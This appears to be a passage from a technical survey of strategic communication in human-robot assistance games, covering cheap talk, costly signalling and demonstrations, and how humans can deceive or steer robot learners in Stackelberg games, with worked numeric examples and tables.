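The economist Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 that there are always unused messages, and that R should believe one if exactly the people it describes would gain from R believing it. This test rules out too much. In the two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.1, H could say "θ is between 0.675 and 0.925", and R would play 0.9 if it believed this. People whose θ is in that range prefer 0.9 to both 0.45 and 0.95, and other people don't, so the new message passes the test and breaks the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues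 note that in the uniform, quadratic case, when there is more than one equilibrium, none survives Farrell's test.

Chen and colleagues' own test concerns only one value of θ, which is θ = 1 in the benchmark. An equilibrium passes if a human with this θ does at least as well in it as she would if she could prove her θ to R. At b = 0.1, R would respond to proof by playing 1.1, giving her a loss of 0.01. In the babbling equilibrium R plays 0.6 and her loss is 0.16, so babbling fails. In the two-interval equilibrium R plays 0.95 and her loss is 0.0025, so that equilibrium passes. Under the same extra condition, Chen and colleagues prove that only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

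Two small changes to the game support the test. The first adds a small chance that the sender tells the truth and that the receiver believes her, whatever their incentives. In the second, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. If strategies satisfy a monotonicity condition, then as either change shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the altered game can approach only cheap-talk equilibria that pass the test. Both changes seem reasonable for people talking to robots, since some people will tell a robot what they want without thinking about strategy.

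*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives another argument, based on learning. It requires players to use monotonic strategies, which roughly means that senders with higher values send higher messages and receivers respond to higher messages with higher actions. Under a standard regularity condition, players who repeatedly best-respond to each other then reach a single equilibrium.

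The benchmark shows how this can work with only two messages, "low" and "high". Suppose that at b = 0.1 H starts by honestly saying "low" when θ is below 0.5. R replies with 0.35 or 0.85. Their midpoint is 0.6, so H starts saying "low" whenever θ is below 0.6. R adjusts its replies to 0.4 and 0.9, and H's boundary moves to 0.65, then 0.675, and so on towards 0.7. H no longer uses the honest code, but R can still learn about θ from her messages.

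*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) compares whole equilibria instead of judging unexpected messages one at a time. An equilibrium is more persuasive than a second one if people who prefer the second would still leave it, one by one, once everyone else who would send the same message had left. In the benchmark at b = 0.1, we can start from babbling and offer H the message "above 0.7". Everyone with θ above 0.775 prefers the reply of 0.95 and uses the message. R infers that anyone who doesn't use it has a θ below 0.775, and lowers its reply to them from 0.6 to about 0.49. People just below 0.775 now do better by using the message too, so R lowers its reply to the rest again. This continues until the boundary reaches 0.7, where H is indifferent between the two replies.

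The reverse process stops partway, because a person with θ near 0 never has reason to give up the report "below 0.7" for a robot that plays 0.6. Zeng acknowledges that in some games the comparisons form a cycle, so no equilibrium is more persuasive than all the others.

These arguments make babbling unlikely between reasoning players, but they assume that both players adjust. If the designer has built a robot that ignores what people say, H cannot escape babbling by choosing different words.

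### Uncertainty about the bias

So far H has known b, which is a strong assumption for someone using a product she did not design. Suppose instead that b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, independently of θ, and that only R knows which. With squared losses, H's expected loss from a message is (m + b̄ − θ)² plus the variance of b, where m is R's estimate of θ and b̄ is the average bias. Her message can't change the variance, so she sends the same messages as she would to a robot with a known bias of 0.1, reporting only whether θ is above or below 0.7.

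This hurts a robot that shares the human's reward (b = 0). It plays 0.35 or 0.85 and loses 0.031, but it would lose nothing if she knew she could trust it. Announcing that b = 0 would not solve the problem, because a robot with b = 0.2 would also gain from her honesty and so would make the same announcement.

Uncertainty about R's bias can also help. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, the average bias is zero, so H has no reason to shade her report in either direction. Complete honesty is then an equilibrium in which R loses nothing and H loses 0.01. If H learned the direction of the bias, she would go back to a single boundary, and R's loss would rise to 0.031 and hers to 0.041. Telling users about a robot's bias could therefore leave both sides worse off, at least with squared losses.

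The robot may also be unsure whether the human shares its interests. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied an investor who does not know whether an analyst shares his interests or wants to push the share price up. They found that any such doubt makes full disclosure impossible. Under some conditions an analyst who shares the investor's interests can credibly report bad news, but never good news, because a biased analyst would report good news too. In the benchmark, if R thinks that H may want less than R does, it has reason to doubt low reports, so an H who agrees with R has trouble convincing it when θ is low.

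### More than one thing to report

Reward parameters in assistance games are often vectors, as in the grid experiment with 3 or 10 features. Extra dimensions can make the human's reports more informative, because the human and robot may disagree in some directions and agree in others.

In one example, a robot R sets the temperature in two rooms. The human H wants θ₁ in one and θ₂ in the other, where θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. R wants both rooms warmer than she does by b = 0.3, and each player's loss is the sum of the losses in the two rooms. If H reports on each room separately, R learns nothing, because b is above 1/4. But she can truthfully report the difference θ₁ − θ₂. Whatever difference she reports, R's estimate of the average of θ₁ and θ₂ stays at 0.5, so R keeps the average temperature at 0.8. She has no reason to lie, because the report cannot cool both rooms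 and she and R agree on how far apart the two temperatures should be.

Reporting the difference halves R's loss, from 0.167 to 0.083, and lowers H's from 0.347 to 0.263. This works for any b, but only if R has the same bias in both rooms. With a small bias, separate reports may do better. At b = 0.1, they give H a total loss of 0.082, compared with 0.103 if she reports only the difference.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) proved a more general result in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* about experts whose own preferences do not depend on what they know, such as a salesperson who wants to sell something whatever its quality. If the expert's information has several dimensions, the expert can always make some credible comparison, such as that one product is better than another. The comparison is credible because exaggerating one product's merits means playing down the other's.

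Credible talk of this sort can still be inefficient. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, compare the outcomes of cheap talk with every outcome that a mediator who knew the facts could bring about. If the sender's payoff does not depend on those facts, then under mild assumptions an outcome is efficient only if the receiver is certain to take the sender's favourite action. So whenever the sender's words change what the receiver does, the mediator could make one player better off without hurting the other.

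*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that a listener who consults two experts about a problem with several dimensions can usually learn everything, even if both are heavily biased. For example, if one resident disagrees with the robot only about the bedroom and another only about the living room, the robot can ask the first about the living room and the second about the bedroom. This method requires a second person who knows θ, but in the standard assistance game only H does.

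### Learning to send and use advice

All of these results describe equilibria, and learning programs might not find them. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, trained a sender and a receiver whose rewards differed by varying amounts. Their sender is an adviser that knows more about the surroundings than the receiver does, not a human user who knows what she wants. It also commits to a policy before each episode, which a sender in cheap talk does not do.

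In their first experiment, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, one third of whom are strong. A recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. If the professor commits to recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones, the recruiter breaks even by hiring everyone recommended, and the professor gets 2/3 on average. The learning programs came close to this policy, with average payoffs of 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter. Without the commitment, the professor would recommend everyone, the recruiter would hire no one, and both would get nothing.

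In the second experiment, the receiver moves around a 10 × 10 grid and earns 1 for each apple it collects and nothing for diamonds. The sender sees the whole grid and recommends moves. Its reward for an apple is the cosine of an angle, and its reward for a diamond is the sine. At 0° its rewards match the receiver's, at 90° it earns rewards only for diamonds, and at 180° it loses 1 for every apple. The sender chooses how often to recommend the receiver's best move instead of the sender's own. The receiver sees about 10% of the grid in one version and about 50% in the other. The table gives average rewards per episode.

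| Angle | Receiver, sees 10% | Sender, receiver sees 10% | Receiver, sees 50% | Sender, receiver sees 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 32.2 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 18.2 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | 35.3 | −3.4 |
| 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | 31.8 | −74.8 |

When the receiver saw little, the sender usually recommended its own best moves, and the receiver bore nearly all the loss from their disagreement. At 90°, the receiver collected about 15 apples and 69 diamonds, although diamonds were worth nothing to it. It still did better by following the advice than by acting alone, which earned it −20.8. A receiver that saw half the grid could earn 11.7 alone, so the sender had to give it better advice for following to be worthwhile. Up to 60°, the sender recommended this receiver's best move more often than it did for the receiver that saw little.

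At 180°, where the two players want opposite things, cheap-talk theory predicts that messages will convey nothing in equilibrium, yet both receivers did better with the hostile adviser than alone. This is probably because the simulation made the adviser recommend a move at every step and let it choose only between its own best move and the receiver's, so it could not send uninformative messages.

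## Demonstrations that cost the human something

In an assistance game, the human H usually shows the robot R what she wants through actions that have payoffs of their own. In the biased paperclip game, for example, she gave up 0.08 on her own two items to hide which one she preferred. Because misrepresenting her wishes this way lowers her own payoff, R has more reason to believe her actions than a message that doesn't affect her payoff. Whether H still gains overall from the misrepresentation depends on how R interprets her actions.

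### When a cost makes a signal believable

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn about job applicants when all of them want to appear productive. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education each has. Spence assumes that education does not make anyone more productive. A level y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money.

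Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises an applicant's wage by 1. The less productive applicants don't get that much education if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones do if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its expectations.

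This works because education costs the more productive applicants less. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would respond to the wage offer the same way and the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds that the signal must also be available in small enough increments. If applicants could get only one or three units of education, one unit would not distinguish the groups, and three would cost the more productive applicants more than they gained.

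Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the applicants are more productive and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less productive applicants end up with 1 and the more productive with 2 − y*/2, which is less than 1.5 for any y* above 1. Raising y* further lowers the more productive applicants' payoff without sorting people any better. There are also equilibria in which all applicants acquire the same amount of education, up to half a unit, only because the employer would assume that anyone with less was less productive.

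Demonstrations often meet Spence's condition for an informative signal, which is that sending it is a smaller sacrifice for some people than for others. For example, someone who likes a cool room loses less by setting the thermostat low than someone who likes a warm one.

### A linear example

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, added a cost of misreporting to the cheap-talk model. Their sender can report anything but loses more the further the report is from the truth. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives reasons for this cost, including penalties if someone checks, the effort of falsifying evidence and a dislike of lying. Someone who demonstrates her wishes also bears the consequences of the actions she demonstrates.

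In both papers the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does, and exaggerates. In the quadratic benchmark R wants the higher action, so H understates instead.

For now, let θ be any real number. H demonstrates x, and R sees x and chooses a. Their losses are

- (a − θ)² + k(x − θ)² for the human;
- (a − θ − b)² for the robot.

For instance, H might set the thermostat on the first evening and R on later ones, and R prefers the room warmer than H does by b. The number k measures how much the demonstration matters to H compared with R's action. If R controls one evening, k is 1, and if it controls ten, k is 1/10.

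To find an equilibrium, suppose that H always understates by some fixed amount d, so that x = θ − d. R adds d back, estimates θ as x + d and plays a = x + d + b. A human who knows this chooses x to minimise

(x + d + b − θ)² + k(x − θ)².

The derivative is zero when (x + d + b − θ) + k(x − θ) = 0. In equilibrium x − θ equals −d, so the condition becomes b − kd = 0, and

d = b/k.

R therefore learns θ exactly and still plays θ + b. H loses b² from R's bias and k(b/k)² = b²/k from her own distorted demonstration, for a total of b² + b²/k. The second loss brings her no benefit, because R reverses the distortion.

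With b = 0.1, k = 1 and θ = 0.5, H demonstrates 0.4. R infers 0.5 and plays 0.6, and H loses 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If she honestly demonstrated 0.5, R would infer 0.6 and play 0.7, and she would lose 0.04. Kartik compares this wasteful signalling to the unproductive education in Spence's model.

The waste is larger when distortion hurts H less. If R controls ten evenings instead of one, k falls to 0.1 and H understates by 1, which is ten times the bias. Her loss per evening that R controls rises to 0.11. She keeps understating until doing more would hurt too much to be worthwhile, and when each unit hurts little, she reaches that point only after many units.

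The calculation doesn't depend on R's prior, because R is certain of θ after seeing x. Kartik and colleagues prove that a separating equilibrium exists on an unbounded line for a broad class of loss functions. They do not prove that it is unique, and they note that equilibria in which the receiver learns less can also exist.

### A robot that takes the demonstration as the truth

Now suppose that R is credulous and believes that θ equals x. It plays a = x + b, and H minimises (x + b − θ)² + k(x − θ)². Her best demonstration is x = θ − b/(1 + k). R's estimate is too low by b/(1 + k), and its action is above what she wants by only bk/(1 + k). Her total loss is

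b²k/(1 + k).

With b = 0.1, k = 1 and θ = 0.5, H demonstrates 0.45 and R plays 0.55. She loses 0.0025 on each part, for a total of 0.005. That is a quarter of her loss with the robot that learns θ exactly, and half the 0.01 she would lose if R could observe θ directly. The credulous robot's mistaken estimate offsets part of its bias, so H can do better with a robot that learns less accurately.

The table shows both robots when b = 0.1.

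| k | H understates to the robot that corrects | H's loss | H understates to the credulous robot | H's loss | Credulous robot's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.080 | 0.0020 | 0.0064 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0200 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | 0.0080 | 0.0004 |

The robot that corrects for distortion loses nothing in any row. Lowering the penalty for distortion hurts H when she faces that robot and helps her when she faces the credulous one. When the penalty is very high, H hardly distorts, so her results with the two robots are nearly the same.

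The credulous robot isn't part of an equilibrium, because it could increase its own reward by correcting its estimate. At k = 1, R could start by adding 0.05 to every demonstration. H would then understate by 0.075, R would add 0.075, and H would understate by 0.0875, with both amounts approaching 0.1. H's loss would rise from 0.005 toward 0.02. With free reports, the corrections grow by b each time and never settle.

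Kartik and colleagues also show that the chance of meeting a credulous listener can make a message costly even when sending it is free. In the benchmark's terms, suppose that reports cost nothing, θ is unbounded and R is credulous with probability q. In a separating equilibrium H understates by b/q. At b = 0.1 and q = 0.5 she understates by 0.2, so a credulous robot plays 0.1 below what she wants and a sophisticated one plays 0.1 above. She has no reason to understate further, because any gain with the sophisticated robot would be offset by a loss with the credulous one. H behaves this way as long as she believes there is a chance of meeting a credulous robot, even if none exists.

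### What the robot needs to know

Both robots are cases of a general rule in which R adds a correction c to the demonstration, estimating θ as x + c and playing x + c + b. H's best response is to understate by (b + c)/(1 + k), so R's estimate differs from θ by

(kc − b)/(1 + k).

A credulous robot has c = 0 and an error of −b/(1 + k). The error is zero only when c = b/k, so the robot must know both b and k to learn θ.

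R knows its own reward, but b is the difference between that reward and H's. A designer who believes that R shares H's reward will set the correction c to 0. If the rewards actually differ by 0.1 and k = 1, R will underestimate θ by 0.05. Averaging more demonstrations of the same kind will not remove this error, because it comes from H's strategy and not from noise.

H's loss under the general rule is (b + c)²k/(1 + k). For corrections of zero or more, a larger c increases her loss, even when it makes R's estimate more accurate. Her loss falls to zero at c = −b, where R copies the demonstration, playing a = x. She can then demonstrate exactly what she wants, so in effect she makes the decision.

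The formula assumes that H knows which correction R uses. If she is wrong, R misreads her even when it knows b and k. Take b = 0.1 and k = 1 again. If H thinks R is credulous but it expects equilibrium behaviour, she understates by 0.05 and R adds 0.1. R then overestimates θ by 0.05 and plays 0.15 above what she wants, for a loss of 0.025. If she instead expects a correction but R is credulous, she understates by 0.1, R plays exactly θ, and she loses only the 0.01 from understating. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) makes a similar point about recommender systems, where users' behaviour depends on their interests, their beliefs about the algorithm and how far they look ahead.

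R may also be unsure of k, because people differ in how much they mind giving a distorted demonstration. Kartik assumes that everything except the sender's private information is common knowledge. Spence notes that an employer cannot tell applicants apart perfectly when signalling costs vary randomly. The linear example shows how this happens. Suppose that k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, that only H knows which, and that R starts with almost no idea of θ, so R cannot learn about k from x. R's best option is then to add the average understatement to x. With b = 0.1, this correction is c = 0.1. A human with k = 0.5 understates by about 0.133 and one with k = 2 by about 0.067, so R's estimate is always off by about 0.033, although the errors average to zero.

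| k | H's loss if R knows k | H's loss if R does not | R's error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.033 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.027 | +0.033 |

When R doesn't know how easily a person can distort their demonstrations, the loss shifts from people who distort easily to people who find it difficult. The second group barely misrepresent their wishes, but R corrects for as much distortion as it would expect from the average person.

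### When θ has a lowest value

H can always demonstrate something lower on an unbounded line, but real demonstrations often have a minimum, such as a thermostat's lowest setting or zero plates on a table. Kartik proves that if θ is uniform on [0, 1] and demonstrations must lie in the same range, R can no longer learn every θ, however large k is. H must understate θ to distinguish herself from people with a higher θ, and when θ is near 0 she runs out of lower demonstrations.

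In the equilibria he studies, translated to the benchmark, R learns the exact value of θ when it is high, while people with a low θ all give the lowest demonstration. At b = 0.1 and k = 1, a person with θ = 1 demonstrates 1, because R already holds the least favourable belief it could about her and she has no worse belief to avoid by understating. Someone with θ = 0.9 demonstrates about 0.816, and people in the middle of the range understate by almost the full 0.1.

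Everyone with θ below about 0.138 demonstrates 0, so R estimates their θ at 0.069 and plays 0.169. The person at the boundary loses 0.02 whether she joins this pool or reveals her θ by demonstrating 0.038. Joining the pool gets her an action closer to the one she wants, but her demonstration is further from θ.

The pool is small, so R learns far more from the demonstration than it would from words. Averaged over all θ, R loses about 0.0002 and H about 0.019. At the same bias, they lose 0.031 and 0.041 with verbal reports, which H can distort without losing reward. H's distortion of her demonstration deceives nobody on average, and she would be better off if she could do without it, but R can rely on the demonstration because distorting it lowers her reward. At k = 1, H's loss is less than half what it is with verbal reports.

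As k grows, fewer people pool on the lowest demonstration, and people come close to demonstrating what they want. As k approaches zero, nearly everyone gives the lowest demonstration, and R learns only what they can add through free reports. Even a small k can matter when the bias is large. At b = 0.3, free reports convey nothing, but in Kartik's equilibria a demonstration conveys something whenever k is above 0.05.

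H might try to avoid this by not demonstrating anything. Kartik adds a costless option of staying silent for cases where the sender always wants to be taken for the most extreme type. In the benchmark, R can then treat silence as coming from an H with θ = 1. No H gains by staying silent, because an honest demonstration also costs nothing and leads to a reply that is at least as good.

### Signals that cost everyone the same

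Some signals, such as filling in a tedious form, take the same effort whatever H wants. They would convey nothing in Spence's example, since all his applicants value a higher wage equally. But in the benchmark, people with a low θ gain more from lowering R's action, so they are willing to put in more effort to do it. Kartik cites a 2000 result by Austen-Smith and Banks that adding such signals, called "burned money", to cheap talk makes full separation possible if the sender can burn enough.

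If R believes H, she can save about 2bε by understating θ by a small amount ε. To remove this incentive, the payment has to rise by 2b for every unit by which the claimed θ falls. When θ is uniform on [0, 1], H pays 2b(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = 1 and averages b.

At b = 0.1, R learns θ exactly, but H loses 0.11 on average, of which 0.01 comes from R's bias and 0.1 from her payments. She would have lost only 0.093 if R had learned nothing and she had paid nothing. A designer who judged this arrangement by how well R learned would call it perfect, even though it leaves H worse off.

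A signal that lowers H's immediate reward may still be worthwhile if H sends it once and benefits for a long time. Users of recommender systems are often in this position. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes a viewer who enjoys some comedies that don't fit her usual taste. She avoids clicking on them, because clicks would change what the platform recommends later.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead such a user must look. The algorithm recommends one of two kinds of content to maximize the time she spends on it. She finds one kind more rewarding but spends longer on the other, more tempting kind once she has started it. She can decide whether to start but not when to stop. To show what type of user she is, she has to turn down the tempting item, even though she would get some reward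 from it.

For example, suppose a user values the rewarding item at 1 and the tempting one at 0.8, and the algorithm recommends the tempting item by default because of its other users. If she turns the tempting item down, she loses 0.8 now and gains 0.2 at each later step. With a discount factor γ, her effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and in Shirali's equilibrium she turns the tempting item down only if this horizon is longer than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending it.

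Shirali then adds a button that does nothing except require a little effort from the user, and the algorithm can observe when she clicks it. Suppose a click lowers her utility by 0.1 and the tempting item holds her attention twice as long as the rewarding one. She can now click and still accept the tempting item almost half the time, which reduces the utility she loses by signalling from 0.8 to about 0.5. The horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. These results assume the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves, so it can interpret a refusal or a click immediately.

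## Robots that take human behaviour at face value

Many learning algorithms assume that people's choices reveal their preferences. Given enough data, such an algorithm finds the preferences that best explain the choices. But a person who knows how the algorithm works can act as if she had different preferences. The algorithm will still converge, as its theorems guarantee, but to the preferences she acted out. The credulous robot in the linear example made this mistake after one demonstration.

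### The robot as leader and the human as follower

Most research on this problem uses leadership (Stackelberg) games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The leader may randomise, and the follower then knows the probabilities. Researchers usually assume that a follower who is indifferent between two responses picks the one the leader prefers, since the leader could normally make the follower strictly prefer that response by adjusting its probabilities slightly.

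A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try out strategies and learn from the responses. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) assumes that followers consider only the current round when they respond, which gives them no reason to mislead the leader. The paper notes that this assumption is consistent with the rest of the literature.

The papers below study games in general, often with examples from security. To apply them here, we can treat the robot R as the leader, because its designer fixes in advance how it will learn from behaviour and act on what it learns. The human H is the follower, and her private "type" corresponds to θ.

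### Imitating another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agency that can patrol one of two conservation areas while a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is type A or type B, with equal probability, depending on black-market prices.

| Agency patrols | Poacher attacks | Agency's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
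| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a type A poacher, the agency does best to patrol area 1 with probability 3/4. The poacher then expects a payoff of 0 from either area and attacks area 1, which gives the agency an expected payoff of 1/2. Against a type B poacher, the agency does best to patrol each area with probability 1/2, which gives both sides an expected payoff of 0.

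To find out which type it faces, the agency could patrol area 1 with probability 3/5 and watch where the poacher attacks. An honest type A attacks area 1 and an honest type B attacks area 2. But if a type A poacher attacks area 2 instead, the agency concludes that he is type B and patrols area 1 only half the time. The false response lowers his payoff by 0.8 in that round, but he then attacks area 1 and has an expected payoff of 1 per round instead of 0. Averaged over both types, the agency's payoff falls from 1/4 to 0.

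To remedy this, Gan and colleagues propose that the leader commit to a menu, which lists a strategy for each type the follower might act like. In this example, the agency keeps its strategy for type A. For anyone who acts like type B, it patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B prefers to attack area 2. A type A follower imitating type B would then have to attack area 2 too and get about −1/3, so he does better to behave honestly and get 0. The agency gives up only 0.005 against type B and averages 0.2475.

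Sometimes the best menu ignores the follower's behaviour. In another of their examples, a leader that trusts what it sees gets a payoff ε, which can be as close to 0 as we like, while a leader that makes the same choice whatever it sees gets 0.5. But deception can also help both players. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to prefer answering cooperation with cooperation, which in effect commits him to doing so. The leader therefore cooperates, and both players get −1 instead of −2.

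Good menus are hard to compute when followers may imitate other types, because a strategy meant for one type can attract another. If followers are honest, the leader can easily find its best strategy for each type separately. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees 1/N of the best possible payoff when there are N types, and prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee substantially more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

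The problem is easier if there are only a few types. It is also easier if the leader can randomise between entries and requires honesty to be every type's best option, because a linear program can then find the best menu efficiently. Randomising can also raise the leader's payoff. In an example with three types of poacher, the agency earns at most 1/3 without randomising, but earns 2/3 with a randomised menu.

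In Gan and colleagues' simulations of randomly generated games, a leader that trusted deceitful followers usually did almost as well as one with honest followers, although the loss grew with the number of follower types. They suggest that harmless or helpful deceptions offset the harmful ones. A robot with a consistent bias may lose more, since the people it serves would all have reason to push its behaviour in the same direction.

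### Acting out false payoffs

In Gan and colleagues' model, the follower must imitate a type from a fixed list. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets him behave as if he had any payoffs. Its main example is an abstract payoff matrix, but the matrix also fits a recommender system that shows adverts on a fraction x of visits. A visit with an advert gives the system 1 and the user 0, and a visit without one gives the system 0 and the user 1. If the user stays away, she gets α and the system gets 0.

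An honest user keeps visiting as long as her payoff per visit, 1 − x, is at least α, where x is the share of visits with adverts. A system that learns this sets x = 1 − α, which leaves her with α. If α is 0.2, it shows adverts on 80% of visits and earns 0.8 per visit, while she gets 0.2. If she instead stays away whenever adverts appear on more than 10% of visits, the system wrongly infers that α is 0.9 and cuts adverts to 10%. She then gets 0.9 per visit and the system gets 0.1.

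In the original example, the follower acts as if α were 1 and gets a payoff of 1. The leader then gets 0 whichever strategy it chooses, so the follower has to rely on it to choose the one he wants. Acting as if α were 0.9 or 0.99 avoids this problem because the leader then strictly prefers that strategy.

Birmpas and colleagues also show that a follower can bring about an outcome this way if and only if it gives the leader at least its maximin value, the highest payoff the leader can guarantee itself however the follower responds. The follower does this by answering every other strategy in a way that hurts the leader. This threat fails if the leader can guarantee itself more than the proposed outcome would give it. The recommender system's maximin value is 0, because the user can always stay away. In the poaching game, the agency can guarantee itself about −0.0025. A type A poacher who could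 behave as if he had any payoffs he chose would therefore get at most about 1.005, only slightly more than the 1 he gets by imitating type B.

To find the best deception, the follower solves a linear program for each of his possible responses. Each program finds the leader's strategy that gives him the highest payoff while leaving the leader at least its maximin value. He picks the best of these outcomes and then has to find false payoffs that lead to it.

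That last step is the hard part of the proof, because threatening the worst response everywhere can produce a pattern of behaviour that no set of payoffs would explain, and a leader might notice. Birmpas and colleagues prove that there is always a set of payoffs that leads to the same outcome, and that an efficient algorithm can find it. A robot checking whether the human's behaviour is consistent would therefore find nothing wrong.

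### Low regret and a poor outcome

These leaders learn the follower's payoffs and then compute a strategy. A robot could instead try different actions and repeat those that earn it the most. Theorists often judge such a learner by its regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret per round as the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's total payoff, all divided by the number of rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the sequence of payoffs.

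*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) shows how a follower can exploit a learner that takes its behaviour at face value. In the paper's example, the leader (here the robot, R) chooses X or Y, and the follower (the human, H) then chooses response 1 or 2.

| R's action | H's response | R's reward | H's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| X | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
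| Y | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Response 1 is always better for H in the current round. If she always chooses it, R earns 0.3 from X and 0.2 from Y, so it settles on X and she gets 0.1. If she answers X with response 2 instead, R earns only 0.1 from X and settles on Y, which gives her 1. Each time R tries X, the false response gives her 0.05 less than response 1 would.

Suppose R chooses X in 50 of 1,000 rounds and Y in the rest, earning 195 in total. Given the human's responses, always choosing Y would have earned 200, so R's regret is only 0.005 per round. But if she had always chosen her best immediate response, R could have earned 300 by choosing X. Regret doesn't include this loss because it compares R's actions using the responses she actually gave, which made X look worse than Y.

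Yu and Chen give a procedure for finding the best manipulation when H knows both players' rewards. She picks the outcome she likes best, plans to answer R's other actions in the way worst for R, and checks that R would then prefer the action she wants. If not, she tries her next favourite outcome. They also give a version for when H has to learn the rewards from noisy observations. In simulations of a random game with five actions per player, manipulation raised H's average reward by about 0.22 when she knew the rewards and by about 0.3 when she had to learn them.

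Some learners are harder to exploit. Hartline reviews results on swap regret, which measures how much a learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In these results the learner is the follower, as R is in a standard assistance game, where H moves first. An opponent can get more from some ordinary no-regret learners than she could by openly committing to a strategy, but she cannot do so against a learner with no swap regret. This protection wouldn't help R in the example above, because R gains nothing by swapping Y for X as long as H answers X with response 2. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) leaves open exactly which kinds of learner a player can learn to steer.

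### Error, teaching and steering

A person may depart from the behaviour a robot expects for at least three reasons:

- **Error:** she chooses an action that she would not have chosen with more care, skill or information.
- **Teaching:** she gives up some immediate reward so that R learns θ accurately, as in the shared-reward paperclip game.
- **Steering:** she acts to get the response she wants, whether or not R's belief is true.

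The same human action can have several explanations. Suppose a robot, R, initially guesses that the temperature a person, H, wants is θ = 0.5. H sets the thermostat on the first evening, and R averages her setting with its guess to estimate θ. R then adds its bias of 0.1 to the estimate and uses the result as the temperature on many later evenings, so H cares little about the temperature on the first. If she sets 0.4, R estimates 0.45 and chooses 0.55.

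| Why she sets 0.4 | Temperature she wants | Error in R's estimate | Result for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: she misreads the dial | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.05 too warm |
| Teaching: she allows for R's averaging and thinks R shares her aims | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 too warm |
| Steering: she allows for R's averaging and its bias | 0.55 | −0.10 | exactly what she wants |

R's estimate is most accurate for the teacher, who gets the worst result, and least accurate for the person who steers, who gets the best one.

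More data can only partly separate these cases. Random errors that average to zero cancel out over many evenings, while the effects of teaching and steering remain. But someone who always misreads the dial in the same direction also produces a lasting gap.

Experiments could help distinguish teaching, steering and error. If H believes that R is not learning, she has no reason to teach or steer, so any remaining departure is probably error. If R's bias changes and she knows it, she will change her behaviour if she is steering but not if she is teaching. Both tests depend on what she believes about R, which a record of her actions doesn't contain. If she suspects a test, she can also keep acting like the person she is imitating.

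No statistical test can detect perfect imitation, because a type A poacher who always acts like type B produces data with the same distribution as type B's. The agency can still reason from the poachers' incentives. Type A gains by imitating type B, but type B gains nothing by imitating type A. Behaviour typical of type A therefore shows that the poacher is type A, while behaviour typical of type B leaves the agency's belief at one half. As in the linear example, a robot can reason this way only if it knows how its reward differs from the human's.

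### What the human must know and keep doing

H can steer R deliberately only if H knows how R learns and which outcomes R prefers, and many people lack this knowledge. Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only her own rewards does best by responding honestly.

But she may be able to find out what R wants. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) study a follower who starts out knowing nothing about the leader's payoffs. By reporting various false payoffs and observing which strategy the leader commits to each time, he can work out his best deception. The number of reports he needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This works only if the leader treats every report as coming from a new person. A user of an online platform could arrange that by opening many accounts, but the owner of a household robot probably could not.

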